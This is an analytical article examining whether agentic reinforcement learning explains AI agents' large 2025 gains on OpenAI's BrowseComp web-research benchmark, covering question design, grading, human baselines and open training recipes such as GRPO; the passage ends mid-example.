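# BrowseComp and the 2025 jump in web research by AI agents: was reinforcement learning the cause?

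## What is the claim, and what must be known to judge it?

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests how well AI systems find information on the web. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In the first results, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard chat model, answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without web access and 1.9% with it. Deep research, an agent OpenAI had launched that February for long web searches, answered 51.5% correctly. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) lists all three figures alongside other agents' scores.

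The gap suggests a claim in two parts. The first is that AI agents' ability to do web research jumped in early 2025, by much more than its earlier trend would predict. The second is that agentic reinforcement learning caused the jump. On this account, OpenAI let a model attempt long search tasks and reinforced the attempts that succeeded, which achieved what training larger models on more text had not. The jump might be real but have another cause, or reinforcement learning might have brought steady gains that one unusual test made look sudden.

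Nobody had BrowseComp scores from before April 2025, so the gap cannot by itself show a break from a trend. Some support for a jump comes from users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had wanted AI search tools for two and a half years, found the 2023 versions very disappointing but judged that the tools had become genuinely useful in the first half of 2025. The gain was about fifty points on BrowseComp but under four on GAIA, an older public test of AI assistants on real-world questions. On GAIA, deep research scored 67.36% on a first attempt, against 63.64% for the previous best system, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Part of the difference arises because OpenAI compared deep research with the best earlier system from anyone on GAIA, but only with its own models on BrowseComp.

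### How a base model becomes a research agent

To make a language model, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Scaling a base model means using a bigger network, more text and more computation. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the model performed about as well as earlier scaling would predict, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*.

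Developers then train the base model for particular behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded examples, such as good answers to users or, for an agent, successful searches. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The grader may compare an answer with a known solution, or it may be a model of what human raters prefer, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) mentions both SFT and human-feedback RL for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. All the models in the BrowseComp comparison therefore had some RL, so the claim has to be about agentic RL specifically.

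A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with more RL and with more test-time compute, the computation used while answering. Results like these are a large part of why people think RL can improve a model more than making it larger can. On the 2024 edition of that exam, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, the much larger GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, and the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%.

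RL still depends on pretraining. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin, who worked on deep research at OpenAI, borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which pretraining is the cake, supervised learning the frosting and RL the cherries on top. Tobin said that around 2015 researchers were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. If he is right, agentic RL works only with a capable base model, so the two causes are harder to separate than the phrase "RL, and not larger base models" suggests.

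An agent is a model that works inside a loop. The surrounding software, or harness, gives it tools and passes the results back. Li and colleagues use a common version of the loop with these steps:

1. The model writes a thought about what to do next.
2. It makes a tool call. A search call sends queries to a search engine, and a visit call opens web pages.
3. The harness returns the result. For a search, this is ten titles with snippets and addresses per query; for a visit, it is a summary of the page that fits the model's stated goal.
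4. The model reads the whole record so far and starts again, until it chooses to give a final answer.

The trajectory of an attempt is its full record, (τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T), where τ is a thought, a is an action, o is the observation that comes back, and a_T is the final answer. The model produces each thought and action from everything before it. For example, to name a television series from facts about three of its actors, an agent might search for one actor, find a candidate series, read that another cast member does not fit the facts, and go back to try a different actor.

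Agentic RL applies the reward to trajectories like this one. OpenAI says it trained deep research "end-to-end", meaning that the developers reward the outcome and let the model choose the sequence of steps. The usual alternative is for a programmer to fix the sequence and call a language model at certain points. Tobin had tried that at a startup and found it quick for prototypes but brittle in real use, because nobody can foresee every turn a search may take and because the models had never been trained to make the decisions left to them.

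### Rival explanations

Several other things could account for some or all of the gap:

- Selected questions: the question writers checked that GPT-4o failed on each question, with and without browsing, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, so its score was bound to be very low.
- Better search tools: a stronger search engine or page reader can put the right document in front of a model that is no more capable than before.
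- More test-time compute: deep research works for 5 to 30 minutes on a request, and a longer search may find more answers whatever the training.
- Imitation of strong agents: a model may learn most of its search behaviour by copying successful trajectories, with RL adding only a little.
- Model size: the network under deep research may have been larger or better pretrained than GPT-4o.
- Leaked answers: once solutions circulate online, an agent can look up the answer instead of working it out.

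Leakage is the least likely explanation for the 51.5% score, since OpenAI reported it when it released the questions. Leakage matters more for later results. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes BrowseComp questions and answers as increasingly exposed through papers, leaderboards and logs. By July 2026, scores were as high as 90.1%, which *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already found that answers to GAIA were widely leaked, and it blocked several websites during testing.

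Test-time compute is hard to separate from RL as an explanation, because RL may work partly by getting a model to use more of it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 830 of the questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They explicitly told Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, to use its search tool, but it made fewer than one search per question on average. OpenAI's o3 made about 24 under the same arrangement. Allowing more searches doesn't help a model that stops after one. If training is what keeps a model searching, then it raises the score by making the model use more computation, and it would be a mistake to count the two as separate causes.

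### Who credits what

Isa Fulford and Tobin, who led the deep research product, give most of the credit for its abilities to end-to-end training. In an interview with Sequoia Capital about three weeks after the launch, Fulford argued that no hand-written program could be as flexible as a model that has learned to react to live web pages. Tobin expected RL on top of existing models to be critical to the most powerful agents. When the interviewer asked how much came from live web access and how much from the chain of thought, Fulford called it "definitely a combination" and credited much of the analytical ability to the underlying o3 model. Since o3 is itself a reasoning model trained with RL, RL still gets a large share of the credit on her account, but that share is split between general reasoning and search. Tobin also singled out the quality of the training data, so neither of them credited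 browsing practice alone. Both spoke before BrowseComp came out, so they were explaining the product's abilities and not its BrowseComp score.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* emphasises computation, reporting that the number of tokens (small pieces of text) an agent used explained 80% of the variance in BrowseComp performance. This is a correlation, and better-trained agents may also use more tokens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the same team found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) attributes the best early BrowseComp result to both specialised methods and substantial test-time compute. The paper also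 reports raising an open agent's score from 0% to 10% by having it split each question into parts and search repeatedly, though that is six correct answers on a 60-question test.

Chen and colleagues stress retrieval, the step that takes a query and returns documents. They argue that tests on the live web don't separate an agent's skill from the quality of its search engine. When they replaced a keyword-matching retriever with a modern one, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.58% to 35.42%, and when they gave it all the relevant documents, it reached 93.49%. So a model without reasoning training could answer nearly all of these questions when it didn't have to find the documents itself. However, o3 scored 63.49% with the same modern retriever, so the choice of model still made a difference.

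Li and colleagues credit their agents' gains to training more than to size, which favours the claim. But they call a first stage of imitation "indispensable", because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from.

### Why the published comparison is not a controlled experiment

GPT-4o and deep research differ in several ways, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment, in which only one thing changes. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the agent as an early version of o3, which OpenAI trained by RL on new browsing datasets to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code. It therefore had a different underlying model from GPT-4o, with training in long reasoning and browsing, and it spent far longer on each question. OpenAI has not published the size of either network.

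The other models that OpenAI tested add little information. The table combines figures from Li and colleagues with approximate ones from Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Score without browsing | Score with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | Chat, on a larger base model | Near zero | Not reported |
| o1 | RL for reasoning | Nearly 10% | Not reported |
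| Deep research | RL for reasoning and for browsing | Not reported | 51.5% |

Only GPT-4o has a score in both columns, and browsing added just 1.3 points, so a search tool evidently helped that model little. The result for o1 suggests that reasoning training added several points even without web access, and agentic RL cannot be the cause of that gain.

The GPT-4.5 row matters most for the half of the claim about larger base models, but it is weak evidence. Weights & Biases' wording implies that GPT-4.5 could browse, but InfoQ lists it among the models that OpenAI tested without browsing. A near-zero score without the web means that GPT-4.5 had not memorised the obscure facts, or could not recall them from such indirect clues. It does not measure how well GPT-4.5 would have searched.

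The most useful missing figure is o3's score with a browser but before its browsing training. The nearest substitutes are scores for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China. Li and colleagues found that it scored 2.0% without tools and 9.5% in their simple search loop, which fits the view that a reasoning model needs training in search to do well. Yet *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports more than 30% for DeepSeek-R1 in a more elaborate workflow, and attributes the result to the workflow. Since a workflow can add that much, it is risky to attribute the whole difference between 1.9% and 51.5% to training.

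Fulford and Zhiqing Sun, the research leads on deep research, also co-wrote the BrowseComp paper, as did several of their colleagues on the project. The benchmark therefore measures the kind of task the team had been training its agent to do, while GPT-4o had no comparable preparation. This overlap doesn't show that the test was unfair, and the question writers checked that an early version of deep research failed on the questions too.

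A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same base model, only one of them trained with agentic RL, using the same search engine, page reader and token limit for both. OpenAI has published no such comparison for deep research.

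## What does a BrowseComp question ask, and why is it hard?

A BrowseComp question gives several vague clues to one thing, such as a person, a book or an event, and asks for its name or a short fact about it. People whom OpenAI calls trainers wrote the questions, and much of the difficulty comes from how they worked.

### How the trainers wrote the questions

According to InfoQ, the trainers started from a fact and built a question around it, usually by combining several characteristics that each fit many things. Suppose a trainer picks a little-known novel and notes that its author once worked as a vet, that the story takes place on a small island, and that a relative of the author painted the cover. The question gives these facts without any names and asks for the title. Anyone who already has the title can confirm each fact in minutes, but it is hard to find because so many pages mention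 vets and islands that there are no obvious search terms.

Each answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change over time. According to Weights & Biases, trainers chose subjects they knew, so the mix of topics reflects their interests rather than what people usually search for.

Trainers then checked that each question was hard. They ran five different Google searches and made sure that the answer did not appear on the first page of results. They also confirmed that existing models could not answer it, and aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark paper, reports that the trainer added criteria if another person found the answer within ten minutes. OpenAI began with 1,287 questions and dropped about 21 whose reference answers were ambiguous or wrong.

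The resulting questions are long and dense. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average question has about 129 tokens and nine linked items, such as people, works and places. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test modeled on BrowseComp, sorts its questions into two types. In a parallel-branching question, the searcher looks for the one thing that fits several independent clues. In a multi-hop question, the searcher has to find one thing before they can use the next clue, for example an island, then its doctor, then the doctor's memoir.

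A trainer who works backwards from an answer knows that it fits every clue but cannot check that no other answer does. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, wrote Chinese questions by the same method, then had AI agents propose alternative answers for people to check. They rejected 115 of 404 hard questions because another answer also fitted. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, found 10 errors among 200 questions sampled from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the English set with a fixed document collection. Some reference answers did not fit one of the clues, and some questions had several valid answers. Human annotators had already screened that version, so the full set may contain a higher share of errors. Because of these errors, even a perfect agent would probably score a little below 100%.

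### How the grading works

The agent returns an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level as a percentage. A language model then compares the answer with the reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect. OpenAI adapted the grading instructions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, according to *BrowseComp*, Lee's (2025) blog summary of OpenAI's paper.

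Short answers are easy for an automatic grader to mark correctly. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 automatic grades by hand, across several search benchmarks, and disagreed with only one. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, an open-source version of the test, also supports OpenAI's low scores for GPT-4o. In that version, GPT-4o scored 0.9% without browsing and, on the first 276 questions, 2.5% with browsing, both only slightly above OpenAI's figures.

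The confidence levels allow a second measurement, calibration, which compares how sure a model is with how often it is right. Inspect Evals uses expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

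Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total number of answers. If a model's stated confidence is always 90% and 10% of its answers are correct, its error is 80 percentage points.

OpenAI reported calibration errors of 69% for GPT-4o without browsing and 82% with it, and Lee cites a figure of 91%, evidently for deep research. Weights & Biases concludes from these figures that browsing made the models overconfident, but overconfidence alone cannot produce 91% under this formula. An agent that is right 51.5% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an error of only 48.5%. To reach 91%, deep research would have to be mostly unsure when right and sure when wrong. That fits badly with another finding Weights & Biases reports, that picking the most confident of several answers was the best way to combine them.

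When Inspect Evals reran the benchmark, its accuracy figures came within a point of OpenAI's, but its calibration errors for GPT-4o without browsing and for o1 were 13 and 17 points lower, respectively. OpenAI may have used a different formula for calibration error, since Inspect Evals found none in the original paper. The accuracy scores are therefore much more trustworthy than the calibration scores.

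### Why finding is slow and checking is quick

Suppose 50,000 novels could be the answer to the invented question, and each clue fits one novel in twenty, independently of the others. The intended novel fits every clue by design. The table shows how many other novels would also fit, on average.

| Clues used | Other novels that still fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 125 |
| 3 | About 6 |
| 4 | About 0.3 |
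| 5 | About 0.02 |

With three clues, about six wrong novels would also fit. A fourth clue leaves a 27% chance that at least one wrong novel fits by accident, and a fifth reduces that to below 2%. This is one reason the questions include so many details.

Now suppose the trainer uses five clues and each takes a minute to look up. Confirming the right novel takes five minutes. Ruling out a wrong one usually takes a single lookup, because 19 in 20 fail on the first clue. But a searcher who tries novels in random order will check about 25,000 on average before reaching the right one, which takes about 26,000 lookups, or more than 430 hours.

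A sensible searcher would use the clues to narrow the candidates first, and much of the skill is in choosing which clues to start from. If the searcher can find a list of all the novels by former vets, only about 2,500 candidates remain, and the expected time falls to about 22 hours. If one well-chosen query combines two clues, about 125 remain, and the expected time falls to a little over an hour.

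A search engine can shorten the work further. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that a precise query often leads straight to a BrowseComp answer, because the engine has already indexed and ranked the right page. Guessing can also shorten the work, since an agent that guesses the right novel only has to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced agents' queries on BrowseComp questions and found that more than half started from something the model had generated itself rather than from a page it had retrieved.

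Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared how many tool calls models made to find an answer and to check one, using a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. The open model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. Two other open models made about 30 calls to search and 11 to check. The difference is much smaller than in the invented example, partly because agents use shortcuts and stop early. GLM-4.5 never answered more than 27% of questions correctly in a single attempt, so for most questions its search wasn't enough.

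OpenAI's agent, Deep research, showed the same pattern. According to Lee, it failed every attempt at 14% of the questions, and Weights & Biases puts the number of attempts at 64. For most of these questions, the agent could find supporting evidence once OpenAI supplied the answer, but it had not come up with the right candidate answer itself.

Recognising the right answer can also be hard unless an agent tests each candidate against every clue. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports on a team of GPT-5 agents that got 335 questions wrong in a first round of grading. For 58% of those questions, a text search showed that the right answer had come up repeatedly in the agents' own records. In a sample of 40 such cases where the team had confidently given a wrong answer, the wrong answer had also come up repeatedly in every case.

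Jason Wei, BrowseComp's lead author, connects this asymmetry to training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because RL can use the verification to assign rewards. A grader with the reference answer can mark a BrowseComp response almost at once. If Wei is right, RL should work especially well on tasks like BrowseComp's, and a large gain there would not imply similar gains on tasks without an answer key.

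### A formal account of difficulty

*REDSearcher* (2026), a framework for training search agents, attributes a question's difficulty to how tightly the clues depend on one another and how widely the evidence is scattered.

To measure the first part, draw the question as a graph. Each item is a node, and each relation between two items is an edge. Then cover the graph with overlapping groups of nodes, called bags, and connect the bags in a tree so that three conditions hold:

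1. Every node is in at least one bag.
2. The two ends of every edge are together in at least one bag.
3. The bags that contain any given node form a connected part of the tree.

The width of such an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one. The graph's treewidth, k, is the smallest width among all such arrangements. Treewidth roughly reflects how many unknowns a searcher must keep in mind at once.

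A simple chain, such as a pupil, the pupil's teacher and that teacher's teacher, needs only bags of two, so k = 1. The searcher can settle one link and move on. In the invented question, the clue about the cover creates a triangle, because the author wrote the novel, the painter made its cover, and the painter is related to the author. All three must share a bag, so k = 2. The searcher may find a novel and author that seem right, then discover that the painter isn't related to the author and have to go back. Four items that are all linked to one another give k = 3.

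*REDSearcher* estimates the cost of reasoning as

C ≈ O(N × d^(k+1))

where N is the number of steps and d is the number of candidates at each step. With five steps and 20 candidates per step, the formula gives these values:

| Structure | k | N × d^(k+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,000 |
| Triangle | 2 | 40,000 |
| Four fully connected items | 3 | 800,000 |

Each extra unit of treewidth multiplies the search effort by d. *REDSearcher* calls the formula a coarse proxy, and its ratios are more meaningful than its totals. Treewidth also doesn't capture much of what makes BrowseComp hard. A question with many independent clues about one unknown novel has a treewidth of 1, but it can take days to answer if tens of thousands of novels are possible. Vague clues make a question harder by raising d, even when treewidth stays low.

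The second part of the difficulty, which *REDSearcher* calls minimum source dispersion, is the smallest number of documents that together contain all the facts needed. If one encyclopedia article covers the vet, the island and the painter, the number is 1, and a single lucky search can answer even a tightly coupled question. Chen and colleagues collected an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question for BrowseComp-Plus, though the minimum may be lower because some of those documents could overlap. When they entered each whole question as a search query, the top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence with a keyword-matching retriever and 14.5% with the best modern one, so one search rarely finds everything.

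*REDSearcher* uses both measures to generate training questions, which it describes as comparable to BrowseComp in difficulty. They are probably easier for people, since annotators solved 47% of them within 30 minutes, a much higher share than people solved on BrowseComp.

### How well people did

OpenAI asked trainers to answer questions they had not written, with a limit of two hours per question. The trainers tried 1,255 questions and reported solving 29.2% of them. Of those solutions, 86.4% matched the reference answer.

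| Outcome | Questions | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, and matched the reference | 317 | 25.3% |
| Solved, but did not match | 50 | 4.0% |
| Not solved | 888 | 70.8% |

The human figure comparable to an agent's accuracy is therefore 25.3%, not 29.2%. The 50 mismatches may come from solvers' mistakes or flawed questions, and the counts don't show which.

The trial shows that a second person can independently find the answers to many of the questions, but that doing so is hard even for people who know how such questions work. *LiveBrowseComp* had a separate group try BrowseComp questions using only web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%, so the low rate was not unique to OpenAI's trainers.

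The trainers had a time limit and worked on subjects that other people had chosen, so the trial does not show the best that people can do. Their score was also low partly because trainers had made questions harder when someone else solved them quickly. The 71% of questions they left unsolved may still be solvable.

Deep research's 51.5% is about twice the human figure, but that doesn't make it twice as good at research. InfoQ notes that people get tired and distracted and have limited memory, which puts them at a disadvantage in a long search for one fact. The human baseline also doesn't show why deep research did so much better than GPT-4o.

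### What the test leaves out

OpenAI compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, which are an incomplete but useful test of coding ability. BrowseComp's most obvious omission is long reports, which are what people usually want from a deep-research agent. *MiroEval* (2026) and *Dr. Bench* (2025) both point out that short-answer tests show little about how well an agent combines its findings into a structured piece of writing.

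BrowseComp questions also contain every detail needed to identify the answer. Real users leave details out, and Lee adds that they may get facts wrong. *InteractComp* (2025) tests agents on ambiguous requests, where the agent has to ask the user for the missing details. Scores on that test stayed at around 6–14% while BrowseComp scores were rising quickly.

The test doesn't measure how well an agent judges sources either. The grader checks only the final answer against the reference, so a correct answer gets the same mark whether the agent relied on one dubious page or compared several good ones. Because trainers looked for indisputable answers, the questions also tend to avoid subjects on which reliable sources disagree.

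## How is a model trained to keep searching?

OpenAI has described only in outline how it trained deep research. Other research groups have published much more detailed training methods for similar agents, and these show how rewarding correct answers can change the way a model searches.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Deep research began as an early version of o3. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Fulford said the idea came about a year earlier, when OpenAI's new reasoning models were doing well at mathematics and science. The team decided to apply the same training methods to browsing. OpenAI's launch post also says that deep research was trained with the same RL methods as o1. The new elements were therefore mostly the tasks and tools.

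OpenAI's system card describes training tasks that ranged from those with a known answer, which a grader could mark automatically, to open-ended ones with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The grader was a model that wrote out a chain of thought before giving its verdict. Fulford said the team also tried to make sure during training that the agent's citations were correct.

Most open recipes train only on tasks with known answers, which are the only training tasks that resemble BrowseComp. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* argues that training on such tasks does not extend to realistic long reports. It proposes continually rewriting the grading rubrics as the model improves, using facts from the model's own searches.

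OpenAI credits the training with teaching the model to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it finds, but it has published no comparison of the model before and after training. In the launch post and system card, OpenAI also doesn't disclose the number of tasks, the RL algorithm, the number of attempts per task or the amount of computation. Nor does it disclose there whether the model first imitated recorded searches, or whether its browser reached the live web during training. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much each factor contributed.

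The open recipes came later, and several of their teams were aiming at BrowseComp. They show that this sort of training can work, but OpenAI may have done it differently. Most of them follow the same order:

1. Generate hard questions with known answers.
2. Remove questions that are faulty or too easy.
3. Fine-tune the model on successful trajectories.
4. Run RL on questions that the model can sometimes answer.

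### Generating hard questions

RL needs thousands of questions, and people write good ones slowly. Earlier teams had generated questions automatically, but Li and colleagues argue that these were too easy to teach a model to keep searching. In the training set for WebDancer, an earlier open agent, more than half of the successful trajectories used only two tool calls, and almost none used more than ten.

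Li and colleagues start from a rare item in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program searches the web for information about it, extracts related people, places and works, and adds them to a graph. It then moves at random to a new item or back to an earlier one, and repeats this until the graph has a set number of links. Going back creates loops and overlapping paths, so a searcher can't follow a single chain from end to end. The program then picks out part of the graph and turns it into a question.

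The program also blurs the clues. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes an initial, and a market share becomes "less than 1%". One resulting question asks for a scientific chronology that ends in the year an unnamed writer of a Christian hymn died. The answer is a tree-ring chronology. OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some of these questions.

*WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the work to a language model. The model gets a starting topic, browses related web pages and writes a question that draws on several sites. It then rewrites the question five times, each time removing the most helpful clues or making them vaguer. In one example, the first and final versions both ask for the minute of the winning goal in an FA Cup final, which was the 83rd. The first version says that Manchester United lost the match and that the goalscorer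 died at 44. The final version calls the club a "First Division giant" and leaves out the scorer's age at death.

The rewriting made the questions harder, though not as hard as BrowseComp. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 86.6% of the original questions and 67.1% of the rewritten ones, and its average number of turns rose from 7.9 to 9.9. Liu and colleagues put three BrowseComp questions into the instructions as examples. Their agent therefore practised on questions in BrowseComp's style, and some of its gain on the benchmark may come from familiarity with the format.

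*REDSearcher* adds links to its graphs to raise their treewidth, and replaces some names with clues that the agent needs a particular tool to solve. For example, a city's name might be replaced with "the place about two hours' drive west of" another city, so the agent has to use a map to identify it.

The questions may not need such elaborate construction. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model write fairly simple questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, then deletes the source article from the collection the agent searches. The agent has to find the fact somewhere else, which may mean combining several pages or checking one against another.

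### Removing faulty questions

Blurring clues can leave a question with several valid answers, or none that a searcher could find. *REDSearcher* puts each question through five checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. A model tries to answer without any tools. If it succeeds, the question is too easy.
2. A program enters the question into a search engine. If the answer appears nowhere in the top 50 snippets, the program drops the question, because the web may not support it well enough.
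3. A model compares the question and answer with the original evidence and looks for contradictions.
4. A strong agent makes several attempts, and at least one has to reach the expected answer.
5. If the agent finds another answer that also fits, the question goes.

Human annotators then examined 500 of the surviving questions and passed more than 85%, which still leaves a substantial number of bad ones. For its RL questions, *REDSearcher* adds another agent that looks up the evidence again, which cut the error rate to about a tenth of what it was.

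Errors in the answer key matter more in training than in testing. An agent loses one mark on a test when the key is wrong, but in RL the same error penalises every attempt that found the true answer and may reward one that gave the key's wrong answer.

### Imitating successful searches

At this point a team has questions and answers, but no examples of how to get from a question to its answer. A stronger model can supply them. Li and colleagues had open reasoning models try the questions, and kept an attempt only if it ended in the correct answer, used more than five tool calls and fitted into 32,000 tokens.

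They then discarded the teacher's thoughts, which were so wordy that a long search would overflow the student's input limit, and had another model write a short reason for each step. In fine-tuning, the student learns to produce these reasons and the tool calls. The training software doesn't score the student on predicting the search results, since the search engine will provide those.

Li and colleagues needed just over 2,000 examples, while Liu and colleagues used about 13,000. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini attempt 15,000 questions and kept the 6,300 trajectories that were correct and properly formatted. *REDSearcher* adds a mid-training stage before imitation, with synthetic exercises in planning, picking facts out of noisy pages and calling simulated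 tools.

Imitation makes it harder to tell how much RL contributes. Long successful searches probably include changes of plan and rephrased queries, so an agent that backtracks after RL may already have learned to do so by imitating them. The teachers used by Li and colleagues were reasoning models, which had themselves been trained with RL, so some of the apparent benefit of imitation may come from the teachers' RL training.

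### How RL uses the reward

For the RL stage, most of the open recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts GRPO with proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, which saves a lot of memory, and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question.

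The model makes K attempts at a question. In *REDSearcher*, attempt k earns a reward r_k of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of the attempt measures how much better it did than the group:

Â_k = (r_k − r̄) / (σ + δ)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The table gives the values for other results.

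| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a much larger effect than a routine success on an easy one.

Training then adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

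J(θ) = E_q [ (1/K) Σ_k min( ρ_k Â_k, clip(ρ_k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_k ) ]

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, and E_q means the average over questions. The ratio ρ_k compares how likely the attempt is under the updated model with how likely it was under the model that produced it. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ_k raises J, so training makes the attempt more likely. If the advantage is negative, training makes it less likely.

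The clip function limits how far one update can go. With ε = 0.2, it holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If an update made a correct attempt with an advantage of 1.73 50% more likely, the unclipped term would be 1.5 × 1.73, or about 2.60. The formula takes the smaller, clipped value, 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08, so making the attempt more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit. *REDSearcher* and several other recipes raise the upper limit somewhat, which leaves more room to reinforce actions that the model rarely tried before.

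In practice, the software usually calculates the ratio for each token. Coelho and colleagues give the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt. So in a successful attempt, a search that led nowhere gets the same credit as the one that found the answer.

Some teams add a small reward for correct formatting. Liu and colleagues use 0.2 × format + correctness, and Li and colleagues use 0.1 × format + 0.9 × correctness. When all eight attempts follow the format, the format reward raises every total equally and subtracting the average removes it, so only correctness affects the advantages.

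### Why the model must sometimes succeed

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing, although the team has paid for eight long searches. The same happens when all eight succeed. Coelho and colleagues give the probability of such a group as

P = p^K + (1 − p)^K

where p is the model's chance of answering the question correctly in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. These are the values for groups of eight:

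| Chance of success per attempt | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |

Training starts with imitation mainly because it increases the share of groups the model can learn from. A model with a 1.9% chance of solving each question, GPT-4o's average on BrowseComp with browsing, would learn nothing from about 86% of its groups. If imitation raised the chance of success from 1% to 10%, the share of useful groups would rise from about 8% to 57%.

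Li and colleagues ran RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the imitation stage. Without it, the model improved more during RL but still ended with much lower scores, especially on BrowseComp. It made more tool calls as training went on, but still far fewer than the model that had imitated first.

How much imitation a model needs depends on where it starts. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with RL alone and reached 44.6% on BrowseComp. Before this training, the model already averaged 27.5% on live-web questions, so a group of attempts would often include a success. Li and colleagues' view that imitation is indispensable may have been right for the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't hold for every later model.

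Teams also choose questions by difficulty. Before each stage of RL, Qu and colleagues have the current model try every question eight times and keep only those it gets right one to seven times. They repeat the filtering as the model improves and raise the limit on the length of an attempt, so the questions become harder and the searches longer. Li and colleagues remove questions that the model always gets right before training starts. During training, when a group of attempts at a question provides no training signal, they replace it with a copy of a group that does. This is two to three times faster than searching for new questions.

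Discarding a question for good can be a mistake, because identical results can occur by chance and the model changes during training. Coelho and colleagues used groups of four attempts. At that size, a question that the model solves a quarter of the time gives four identical results about 32% of the time. They put such questions back into the pool, and about 20% of all the questions later went from useless to useful. By the end of training, recycled questions made up roughly three quarters of the useful groups. Some had been too hard until the model improved, while others had been too easy until the model's behaviour drifted and it began to get them wrong.

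### How a reward for the answer can teach backtracking

In most of these recipes, the reward depends almost entirely on the final answer, and in none of them does anyone label individual steps as good backtracking or well-phrased queries. Such a reward can still change how the model searches, because successful attempts tend to involve different search behavior from failed ones.

Return to the group of eight attempts with two correct answers. Suppose the model dropped its first candidate and started again in four attempts, including both of the correct ones. In the other four it stuck with the first candidate and was wrong. Adding up the advantages gives these totals:

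- Starting again: 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3.
- Sticking with the first candidate: 4 × −0.58, or about −2.3.

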